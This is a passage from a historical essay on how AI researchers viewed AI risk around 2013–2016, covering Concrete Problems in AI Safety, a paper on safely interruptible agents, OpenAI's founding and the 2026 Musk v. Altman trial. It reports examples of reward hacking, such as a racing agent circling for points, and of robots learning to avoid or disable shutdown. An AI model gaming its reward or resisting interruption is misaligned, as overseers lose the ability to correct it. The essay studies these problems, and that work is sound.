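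The list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher was concerned. But it can't be used to estimate how many were, because Alexander went looking for them, with help from people at MIRI and FLI. His criteria were also loose enough to include researchers who expected superintelligence soon but weren't afraid of it. Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs. Only Legg held a senior post at one of the big technology companies, so the list is a poor guide to what research directors thought.

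A 2016 survey of researchers at two machine-learning conferences, which Slate Star Codex discussed the next year, is better evidence of how common such views were. About 70% said Russell's argument described at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

Alexander thought that the people who gave the warnings and the people who rejected them all wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and that neither side wanted panic or a ban on research. In his view, they differed mainly over when to begin. This is true of LeCun, and of Horvitz, who thought even a small chance of disaster justified some effort, but not of Ng, who gave no sign of wanting anyone to start.

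### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, does not fit either camp. Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, published in The New Yorker in November 2015, describes Bostrom meeting Hinton at a conference in London. Hinton said that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

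Hinton told Khatchadourian that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Robert Oppenheimer had used the same word about the atomic bomb, as Hinton surely knew. Hinton also said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky had feared builders who wrongly believed that their AI would be safe. Hinton did not believe this and carried on anyway. Better arguments from Bostrom would not have stopped him, because he did not dispute the ones he had heard.

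### What they have said since

Hinton has changed his mind more than any of the others. He left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely, and said he no longer thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more. That month he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 he signed another calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

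LeCun has not changed his position. In August 2025, when Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards people, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal for machines that can act only to carry out the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as obedience and empathy. Ng said that summer that AGI was overhyped. Kurzweil still forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and remains optimistic about it. Hawkins, who had once expected to finish his work on the cortex in less than five years, said after ChatGPT appeared that people would come to feel as comfortable with such programs as they do with a calculator.

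## Researchers without executive power at Baidu and Google

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun could tell reporters that AI was no threat without worrying about their next job. Students and junior researchers who disagreed needed people of that rank to supervise them, hire them and let them publish.

### A student in Montreal

David Krueger chose to study deep learning in late 2012, after watching Geoffrey Hinton's online course. Three years earlier, he had heard a short lecture on neural networks that ended with the usual conclusion that they didn't work. Hinton convinced him that they did, and Krueger lowered his guess for when human-like AI would arrive from at least a century away to a couple of decades. In his 2026 recollection, *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter the field largely out of fear of human extinction.

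Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing people, or had not thought about it. Mostly they had not thought about it. He kept quiet at first, until a labmate asked the table over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

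One of Krueger's supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, a leader of deep learning who now campaigns about the danger of AI. When newspapers covered Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bengio said that people read too much science fiction. He played down the concerns on Radio Canada and sent his research group the broadcast, along with an article criticising FLI's open letter. Krueger replied to the whole mailing list that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the research priorities attached to the letter lacked urgency, probably because FLI wanted more signatures. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

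Krueger remembers that virtually everyone he talked to mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. He does not mention losing a place, a reference or a paper over it, and a famous professor took him seriously enough to write 11 replies to him when he was a master's student. By Krueger's account, Bengio soon accepted that a few people should work on the problem. Krueger has campaigned on AI risk for years and may remember the early opposition as fiercer than it was. The email he reproduces is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. In it he told his colleagues that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

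Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company made its first safety hire in "2013 or so", and that the man agreed to work on safety only part-time because he worried that giving up his other research might hurt his career. He had already published on AGI safety and Legg wanted him to do more of it, so he must have been worried about what the rest of the field would think.

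In a video that Anthropic published, one of its founders, a former physicist, said that the AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapsed, had left AI researchers "psychologically damaged" and feeling forbidden to have ambitious ideas. People must believe that AI will become powerful before they can fear that it will become too powerful, so a taboo on ambition also discouraged talk of danger. This would explain why people who built AI for a living thought Krueger was crazy. Another founder, an engineer, asked his advisers in 2016 how he could help with AI safety. Some told him he would have to be superb at decision theory, others said no "crazy AI thing" was coming, and only a few encouraged him.

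### What Amodei and Olah believed

Dario Amodei studied the brain for his physics doctorate at Princeton and moved into AI when it started to work. At Baidu he helped lead the development of Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said that a network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could understand Americans perfectly but do terribly with a British or Indian accent. Engineers don't normally accept such silent, random failures in anything that matters.

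Amodei came across a much worse example at Google, whose photo software labelled black people as gorillas. He blamed training data in which most of the people were white, and was struck that the network gave no warning when its input was unfamiliar. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016) of an interview for FLI, he said that failures like these had started his interest in safety, and that the stakes would rise as the systems became more powerful and began to control physical things.

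Legg says that he has known Amodei since about 2005 and that they talked about AGI safety on and off, so Amodei had heard about the problem years before he worked on accents in speech recognition. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. By July 2017 he saw no reason in principle why a powerful enough AGI could not destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough, but he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this likely. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue.

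There is no sign that Amodei asked Baidu to do anything about AI risk, or that he changed Ng's mind. At Google he found an ally in Chris Olah, who sat at the next desk. Olah had no undergraduate degree and had met Amodei at 19. At Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, Olah worked on DeepDream, which turned the patterns a network had learned into strange pictures. Amodei later described him as one of the first people to try systematically to open the "black box" of neural networks. This work bears directly on safety because it is hard for engineers to predict what a network will do without knowing what it has learned.

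### Twenty conversations at Google Brain

Amodei disliked how people who worried about AI wrote about it. They discussed utility functions and incentives in the abstract, relied on unstated assumptions, and proposed nothing an engineer could work on. Most machine-learning researchers thought that AI safety meant fear of malevolent robots, or worried that talking about it would encourage that fear. There was already useful research on how learning systems go wrong, but it was scattered, and specialists in one problem often ignored the others. Amodei and Olah decided to gather it in one place and add a research agenda.

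Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, at Google Brain, recruited Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, John Schulman at OpenAI and Dan Mané, also at Google Brain, to help write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they published in June 2016. Musk's grant programme at the Future of Life Institute paid for part of Christiano's work.

One of the founders in Anthropic's video, evidently Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously, so the plan was to list problems that most researchers would find reasonable and have credible people at several institutions sign the list. He remembers talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

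Twenty conversations are a lot for one paper, which suggests that he expected some resistance. But neither he nor Amodei describes anybody at Google trying to stop them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks the Brain team for a supportive environment and for "encouraging us to publish this work". It also thanks Jeff Dean, who led the team, and Peter Norvig. Acknowledgements are usually polite, but the remark about publishing was optional. The paper also thanks Krueger for detailed feedback, which he gave about a year after his argument with Bengio.

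Google's managers let their staff write, publish and talk about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei presented the paper in a public lecture of the same name while he was still at Google Brain. Nothing suggests that the managers gave him a safety team or a say over Google's products. He moved to OpenAI around July, a month after the paper came out, because he liked its researchers and thought it was a good place to study safety alongside AI research.

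### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues limited the paper to accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that designers had not intended and had caused by designing a system badly. They imagined a robot that cleans an office and learns from rewards, and they described five ways in which it could go wrong:

- Side effects. The robot earns points for moving a box across the room, so it knocks over a vase that is in its way. Deducting points for the vase does not protect anything else in the building, which is the difficulty Russell described with his power station.
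- Reward hacking. The robot earns points when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision or covers the mess with something.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. It could ask people about every object, but then they might as well clean the office themselves, so it has to learn their wishes from a few answers.
- Safe exploration. The robot learns by trying things. It can safely experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
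- Changed conditions, or "distributional shift". Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory, and it may be just as confident there.

In the first two cases, the designer has given the robot the wrong goal. In the third, the goal is right but impractical to check often. In the last two, the robot has the right goal but does harm because it has not yet learned enough.

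"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why the vase problem is harder to fix than it looks. If the designer deducts points for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot will try to prevent every change, including changes that people make. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it on somebody.

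Another idea is to limit the robot's influence by penalising its empowerment, a measure in bits of how much its choice of actions can affect what happens next. However, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash the vase at once so that it could not smash it later. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents these ideas as starting points and does not claim to have solved anything.

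Amodei soon had a real example of reward hacking at OpenAI, where a program learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without ever finishing the race. For *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a DeepMind team built small artificial worlds around several of the problems in *Concrete Problems* and tested two standard learning algorithms in them. Both became good at earning the reward they could see, but failed where it differed from what the designers wanted. The team had expected this because neither algorithm could detect the difference. The experiment showed that the problems arise by default, but it did not show that they would be hard to fix.

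### Leaving out superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom on superintelligence but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. In their survey of related work, they listed FHI and MIRI under "Futurist Community".

Amodei preferred to find a present-day version of a future problem, work on that, and improve the solution as AI improved, mainly because nobody can run an experiment on a machine that doesn't exist. He distrusted long chains of untested reasoning. A network that fails on an unfamiliar accent and an AGI that trains in a simulation before acting in the real world both face conditions that differ from their training. An engineer could do this work while agreeing with Ng that AGI was centuries away.

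In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), an interviewer asked Amodei whether companies would solve such practical problems anyway. He answered that safety research has more benefit in the long run than the short run, so companies will do too little of it. He also thought that researchers had put most of their effort into making machines predict and act, and very little into giving them complicated goals. He thought the goals mattered most, and that people would have hardly any practice at setting them if AGI arrived before that changed.

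However, some dangers may appear only in powerful machines. If a cleaning robot hides from its owner, the owner can still pick it up and reprogram it. The warnings were about a machine that its owners could no longer correct, and the paper only briefly mentions the problem of shutting down a machine that resists. Amodei agreed that powerful systems almost certainly had dangers of their own. He was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance, so he wanted to start with the problems researchers could already work on and leave the rest until later. This plan has the same weakness as Goertzel's plan to learn from early systems, because if AI improves suddenly, there may be no time to solve the remaining problems. Amodei said that nobody knew whether a machine would "rocket past" human level.

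Some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI were broadly supportive but had objections. Many of them doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet, and some saw his research as ordinary machine learning with no clear link to AGI. Amodei said that they might be right, but that he would still be fairly happy because he would have done good machine-learning research. This answer is a little too comfortable, because research that makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful, which may bring AGI closer. He conceded that his work might speed up progress slightly, but he gave no estimate.

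The speaker who seems to be Olah now thinks that the list of problems "hasn't held up that well" and did not really contain the right ones. He still considers the paper important because it helped persuade researchers that there was something real to study. Unlike FLI's open letter, *Concrete Problems* also proposed specific experiments. One was to build something Amodei could have used at Baidu, a speech recogniser that reliably signals when it may be wrong. It would be trained on a standard set of recordings and tested on noisy and accented speech.

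### A robot that doesn't mind the button

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who was at both FHI and MIRI, wrote a paper about shutting down AI systems and presented it in New York that June. *Safely Interruptible Agents* cited Omohundro and Bostrom on the idea that a superintelligent machine may resist being shut down, and offered a counterexample.

They began with a robot in a warehouse. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. Working outdoors therefore earns about 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted to protect it from the rain but accidentally taught it to avoid the place where people switch it off. Another robot might learn to disable the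 switch.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to have the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They showed that one common algorithm, Q-learning, already does this. After each action, Q-learning estimates the action's value as the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a human forces the robot to do something else next, the estimate does not change, because the formula uses the best action whether or not the robot takes it. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes. It therefore lowers its estimates for the actions that led to the interruption, and the robot learns to avoid being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to correct Sarsa. They also proved that even an ideal learner, which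 no real computer could run, could be made safe to interrupt in a large class of environments.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) welcomed this as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building a machine that accepts correction. But the proof has two large gaps. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designer had given the robot the right goal, whereas MIRI was mainly worried about a superintelligence with the wrong one. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. The robot has to explore enough to learn its job, so early in training it must sometimes carry on after a human presses the button, though the chance that it stops rises towards certainty. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot, but people would want the button on a dangerous machine to work the first time.

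Newspapers were more excited by Orseau and Armstrong's paper than its mathematics justified. The abstract mentioned a "big red button", and MIRI (2016) listed seven outlets, including BBC News and Newsweek, whose coverage it called "often hyperbolic". Amodei and colleagues had left out superintelligence partly to avoid such attention. Orseau was freer to mention superintelligence because one of his company's founders had been warning about it for years. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised the collaboration as Oxford academics "teaming up with DeepMind" to make AI safer, and DeepMind evidently didn't mind the association.

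### The first safety jobs

It is hard to say when any of these companies first employed someone to work on safety full-time. TIME reports that Legg has led DeepMind's technical safety team since the company's founding in 2010. But if the team's first recruit joined in about 2013 and worked part-time, Legg must have been its only member for the first few years, and he was also chief scientist. Orseau and Armstrong's paper shows that DeepMind was paying for safety research by 2016, but not that anyone worked on it full-time.

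The best evidence about safety jobs at Google outside DeepMind is Amodei's speaker biography for his and Horvitz's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*. It lists his work at Google as "natural language processing and safety", so safety was at most part of his job. There is no sign that Baidu had a job that included safety work.

The only firm numbers are for OpenAI in July 2017, when Amodei and Christiano made up the safety team in a staff of about 55. They were about 4% of the staff, or 5% with a third person who was due in a few weeks. Amodei also did some research outside safety to keep up with where AI was going.

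By March 2018, applicants were less afraid of the subject. That month, Jan Leike of DeepMind said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that his team would love to hire more people with machine learning doctorates, but that there were too few of them.

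## The founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI in December 2015, largely because they feared what Google might do with AGI. Amodei joined the laboratory about seven months later. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a Californian firm that finances and advises start-ups. Musk later told a jury that he had helped to start OpenAI because of an insult. Before the launch, he had tried to buy DeepMind ahead of Google, hosted a fruitless meeting of DeepMind's safety council at SpaceX, and paid for academic research on AI safety.

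### The quarrel with Larry Page

In April 2026, Musk testified about OpenAI's origins in a lawsuit against the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that it would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said he called this insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. The Indian Express quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because of that word. He said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit.

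Sources disagree about when this conversation happened. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dated it to 2015. Business Insider (2023), relying on The New York Times, places the insult at Musk's three-day 44th birthday party in Napa Valley that year. *The control key* (2023), TIME's extract from Isaacson's biography, says the two men argued at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. They often argued about AI, so they may well have done so at both parties.

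Altman had proposed a new laboratory, and Musk had agreed to his plan for governing it, before Musk turned 44 on 28 June 2015. If Page used the word at the 2015 party, the project was probably already under way. If he used it in 2013, Musk waited two years before acting on it and tried to buy DeepMind in the meantime. The insult may have made Musk more determined, but it is a poor explanation for the founding of OpenAI.

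It may not have ended Musk and Page's friendship either. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* reports that in 2016 Fortune still included them on a list of secret best friends in business, though the list may have been out of date. Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him for a more ordinary reason, after he hired one of Google's best researchers.

Page seems never to have given his own version in public. The closest substitute is in *Life 3.0*, by Max Tegmark, the president of FLI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays a summary in which Page argues passionately that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and that the best minds should win. Tegmark was hardly neutral, since Musk had given FLI $10m, but his account makes it more plausible that Page said something like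 what Musk remembers. It doesn't confirm that Page was content for everyone to die. In the newspaper version he expected people to merge with machines, so he may not have thought of the result as extinction.

### From an email to a laboratory

The 2015 emails are better evidence than memories of a party, although they became public through the lawsuit and the two sides' publicity about it. Altman, who had blogged about machine intelligence earlier that year, wrote to Musk on the evening of 25 May that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid as if they worked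 at a successful start-up. He added that they would of course support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

DeepMind's founders had also reasoned that somebody would build AGI, so it should be the right people. The only advantage Altman claimed for his team in his email was that it would not be Google. He gave no reason to think it would be more careful than DeepMind, whose chief scientist had been worrying about extinction for years.

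Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists it among the trial exhibits. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called the version of the future "that seems the safest". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get shares in YC's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, which he wanted to hold back until the laboratory was running. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

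That summer the two men met researchers over dinner to discuss the idea, and by the autumn they were arguing about structure. In an email on 20 November, Musk objected to a draft that made the laboratory look like a subsidiary of YC, and said it would probably be better to have an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. OpenAI later published this email to show that he had questioned the non-profit structure from the start. But in another email that month, which is among Field's exhibits, he suggested an independent, "pure play" charity. He seems to have been thinking aloud, and neither side's lawyers could fairly claim that he had held one view throughout.

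In the same exchange he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He offered to give it time he would otherwise have spent on SpaceX and Tesla. His first idea for a name was Freemind, in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

The hardest person to recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a leading neural network researcher at Google, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference in January. Musk testified that Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and he proposed raising everyone's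 pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money for investors. Sutskever was research director, Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and the chief technology officer was Brockman, who had come from the payments company Stripe. The donors included Peter Thiel, whose firm had supplied most of the initial funding for DeepMind, now OpenAI's rival.

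### The billion dollars

The announcement said the funders had committed $1bn. Three weeks earlier, Brockman had been working with a figure of $100m. Musk told him they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and proposed announcing $1bn. He said the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others did not provide.

According to OpenAI's own figures, it received less than $45m from Musk and more than $90m from other donors (Fortune, 2024). The total is roughly $135m, about a seventh of the $1bn announced. OpenAI was already in a legal dispute with Musk and had a reason to understate his share, but its figure is consistent with Roytburg's of at least $38m. Field reports that by 2017 Musk was usually giving $5m a quarter, a rate at which $1bn would have taken him 50 years.

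OpenAI had not spent $1bn by 2018, but the announcement had said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. Still, Musk chose the figure for how it would sound. If he had kept his promise to make up the difference, he would have owed close to $900m.

### Where safety stood at the start

Altman told Musk in June that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In the months before the launch he turned this into two specific proposals, both in Field's list of exhibits:

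- In October he suggested a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members and up to three more to join within a year. It would be a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous.
- On 20 November he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

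These proposals share two weaknesses with the safety board that DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google. They cover the release of a dangerous technology but not its development, and the people giving the second approval would also have run the laboratory. Altman's plan to add two outsiders would not have helped much, because a board of three founders would have elected them "by majority vote".

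Neither proposal appeared in the announcement. It said that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, but it did not mention extinction or safety research. Its only reference to safety was the word "safely". The copy that Conn reproduced for FLI that day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015) says that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words from OpenAI's website. The website now says only "as possible". It isn't clear when OpenAI dropped "safely", or whether anybody thought the change was important.

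OpenAI named nine founding staff, all engineers and scientists, and gave none of them the job of working on safety. One of them, John Schulman, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* within months, but the laboratory had no safety specialist until Amodei arrived in the summer of 2016. This was odd for a laboratory that existed, in its co-chair's opinion, because of an existential threat, though perhaps forgivable for a start-up of nine people.

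The people OpenAI consulted were no more alarmed. Its five outside advisers included Yoshua Bengio, who had recently told his research group that people worried about AI read too much science fiction. Of the five people Altman had wanted in June to govern the technology, only he and Musk were in the announcement. In October Altman had hoped to have Gates "locked down next week", but Gates was not among the donors, and neither were Omidyar and Moskovitz. OpenAI therefore began without the outside governors Altman had planned, who might have been able to stand up to him and Musk.

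### The dispute over openness

OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders presented this openness as a safety measure. In an interview published on launch day, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether they might be arming a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that people already keep Dr. Evil in check because most humans are good and can act together against him, and that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one in the same way. He said the real danger was a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

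Scott Alexander quoted this exchange six days after the launch in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders had answered the wrong question because they assumed that somebody would be able to control a superintelligence. If Dr. Evil could do that, he argued, humanity would already have solved the hardest part of the problem. Alexander worried more about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing to finish first. Dr. Good can win only if he knows more, and if he publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on his AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

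He compared OpenAI to a group of well-meaning people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household, even though getting a detail wrong usually destroys a hemisphere.

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and people could control it easily, since they would have time to adjust many roughly equal systems. His objection depended on a hard takeoff, the sudden leap to superintelligence that Goertzel had thought unlikely. He argued that evolution took perhaps 20 million years to get from cows to people with spears, but people took only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons, so small gains in intelligence near the human level may have enormous effects. This is suggestive, but most of the gain from spears to nuclear weapons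 came from people accumulating knowledge over many generations, not from improvements in their brains.

He also took the danger of concentrated power too lightly. He wrote that even Google taking over the world would not be on the same scale as the destruction of the human race. But a permanent dictatorship could ruin humanity's future without killing anyone, which would make it an existential risk too. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that people in the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and she thought the fear of concentrating such power was justified.

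*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) was the first careful analysis of the question. Bostrom separated the control problem (getting an AI to do what its designers intend) from the political problem (getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good). He thought openness might help with the political problem but expected it to make the control problem harder, because laboratories that share their algorithms will be closer together at the end of the race. If a working AI needs six more months of safety work, a team with a two-year lead can do it and stay ahead, but a team whose rivals are a month behind will lose its lead to somebody who skips the work. The same applies if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

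Bostrom also answered the argument that many AIs would keep each other in check. He argued that if laboratories copy one another's code, their AIs may all have the same flaw. He also argued that competition among many humans did not protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them.

Openness might not even stop a small group from winning. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which an AI requires *k* separate ideas. If one researcher has a probability *p* of finding each idea in time and a large group has a probability *q*, the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find all of them. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, ten such researchers together have about a 65% chance, or 6.5 times as much. When everybody works in secret and the AI needs five ideas, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed. If other people have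 published four of the five ideas, the group's advantage falls to 6.5. Openness thus gives an unknown outsider a much better chance of supplying the last idea and, if a sudden takeoff follows, of controlling the AI alone. If computing power matters most, openness instead favours whoever owns the most computers, which in 2015 was probably Google.

Bostrom called his analysis preliminary and did not condemn openness in general. He thought sharing safety techniques was probably good from any perspective, and publishing basic research was probably beneficial in the short run. He thanked DeepMind's three founders for comments, so he had heard from OpenAI's main competitor, but his arguments do not depend on their comments.

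Bill Hibbard, one of the founders' defenders, replied directly to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects, partly because of the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would need. This answers the comparison to bombs made from car parts well, because a careless person can't switch on a machine he can't afford. It answers the race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral less well, because Dr. Amoral may run a large company that can afford one.

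OpenAI's founders privately accepted much of the criticism. On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance, unnamed in the released copy, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

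Sutskever's email, sent 22 days after the launch, justified openness for the time being as a way to hire people, whereas the public had heard it defended as protection against tyranny. The email was not a complete reversal, because Altman's plan of June 2015 had already mentioned a continuing discussion about what to publish and what to keep back. In March 2016 Brockman also prepared an answer for a Wired fact checker saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The hiring argument was sound because, as Bostrom noted, good researchers like to publish to build their reputations, so a laboratory that wants them has a selfish reason to be open.

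### What the trial settled

The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business, and sought more than $150bn in damages. The exhibits are more useful than the testimony as evidence about 2015. The October email about a Safety Board and a second key shows that Altman had thought about who could veto a release, though the announcement gave no indication of this.

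Musk's testimony is less reliable where it can be checked against the emails. He told the court that he came up with the idea and the name and recruited the key people. The earliest known written proposal is Altman's, dated 25 May, though the two may have talked before then. The first name Musk suggested was Freemind. He did help with recruiting, and on launch day he offered to call anyone who was wavering.

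Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's worries about AI grew whenever somebody else was in charge. Savitt did not dispute that AI might be dangerous. Musk said that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anybody else had ever said that was the purpose of the meeting. Savitt's suggestion about Musk's worries has some support from 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that he was asking for a structure that could give him absolute control of an AGI. It has less support from 2015, when Musk agreed to be one of five governors. He did say that governance was critical before he paid, but any large donor might say that.

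On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The jurors did not decide whether the founders had promised in 2015 that OpenAI would remain a non-profit for ever, or whether anyone had broken such a promise. They were also not asked whether AI could cause human extinction, and the judge had limited what an expert witness could say about it. She remarked on the irony that Musk was building a company in a field he called dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that the case had hurt both sides. Musk has said he will appeal.

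### Whether fear of AI sped up the race

Musk wanted to prevent one company from dominating AI. In July 2026 he conceded that he might have made things worse. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) paraphrases his interview with the editor of The Economist, in which he said that founding OpenAI, and the later departure of Anthropic's founders, had sped up the race. Musk had just lost a lawsuit against OpenAI and owned a competitor, so he had reasons to speak badly of it. But he was also admitting his own mistake, which people rarely do falsely.

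Critics had said this long before. The online essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it might have been alone, and that OpenAI made it easier for more competitors to appear by publishing its results. This is Bostrom's point about losing the option to pause, applied to DeepMind and OpenAI.

The emails show that the founders saw themselves as in a race from the start, which did not encourage anyone to take extra time over safety. DeepMind was preparing counteroffers before OpenAI was announced. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that they needed a "high sense of urgency" and should achieve something significant within six to nine months. A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental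 stress".

The counterargument is Altman's premise that nobody could have stopped AI anyway. Google and Facebook were already spending far more than OpenAI, and they would have continued even if Musk had not funded it. A third laboratory with a few dozen people added little to the total in 2016. OpenAI made much more difference after it released ChatGPT in 2022 and showed other companies what such a product was worth. Another company might have done this a year or two later, but nobody can say how long the delay would have been. Critics can therefore argue convincingly that OpenAI sped up AI development, but not by how much.

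Altman's argument also assumes that the new group will be enough of an improvement on Google to make up for the extra competition. Without that assumption, even if nobody can stop a technology, it doesn't follow that one more group should hurry to build it. In 2015 the founders could support the assumption with a non-profit structure and a promise to share the benefits, but they had no safety staff and no result that DeepMind lacked.

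### Whether the fear served the industry

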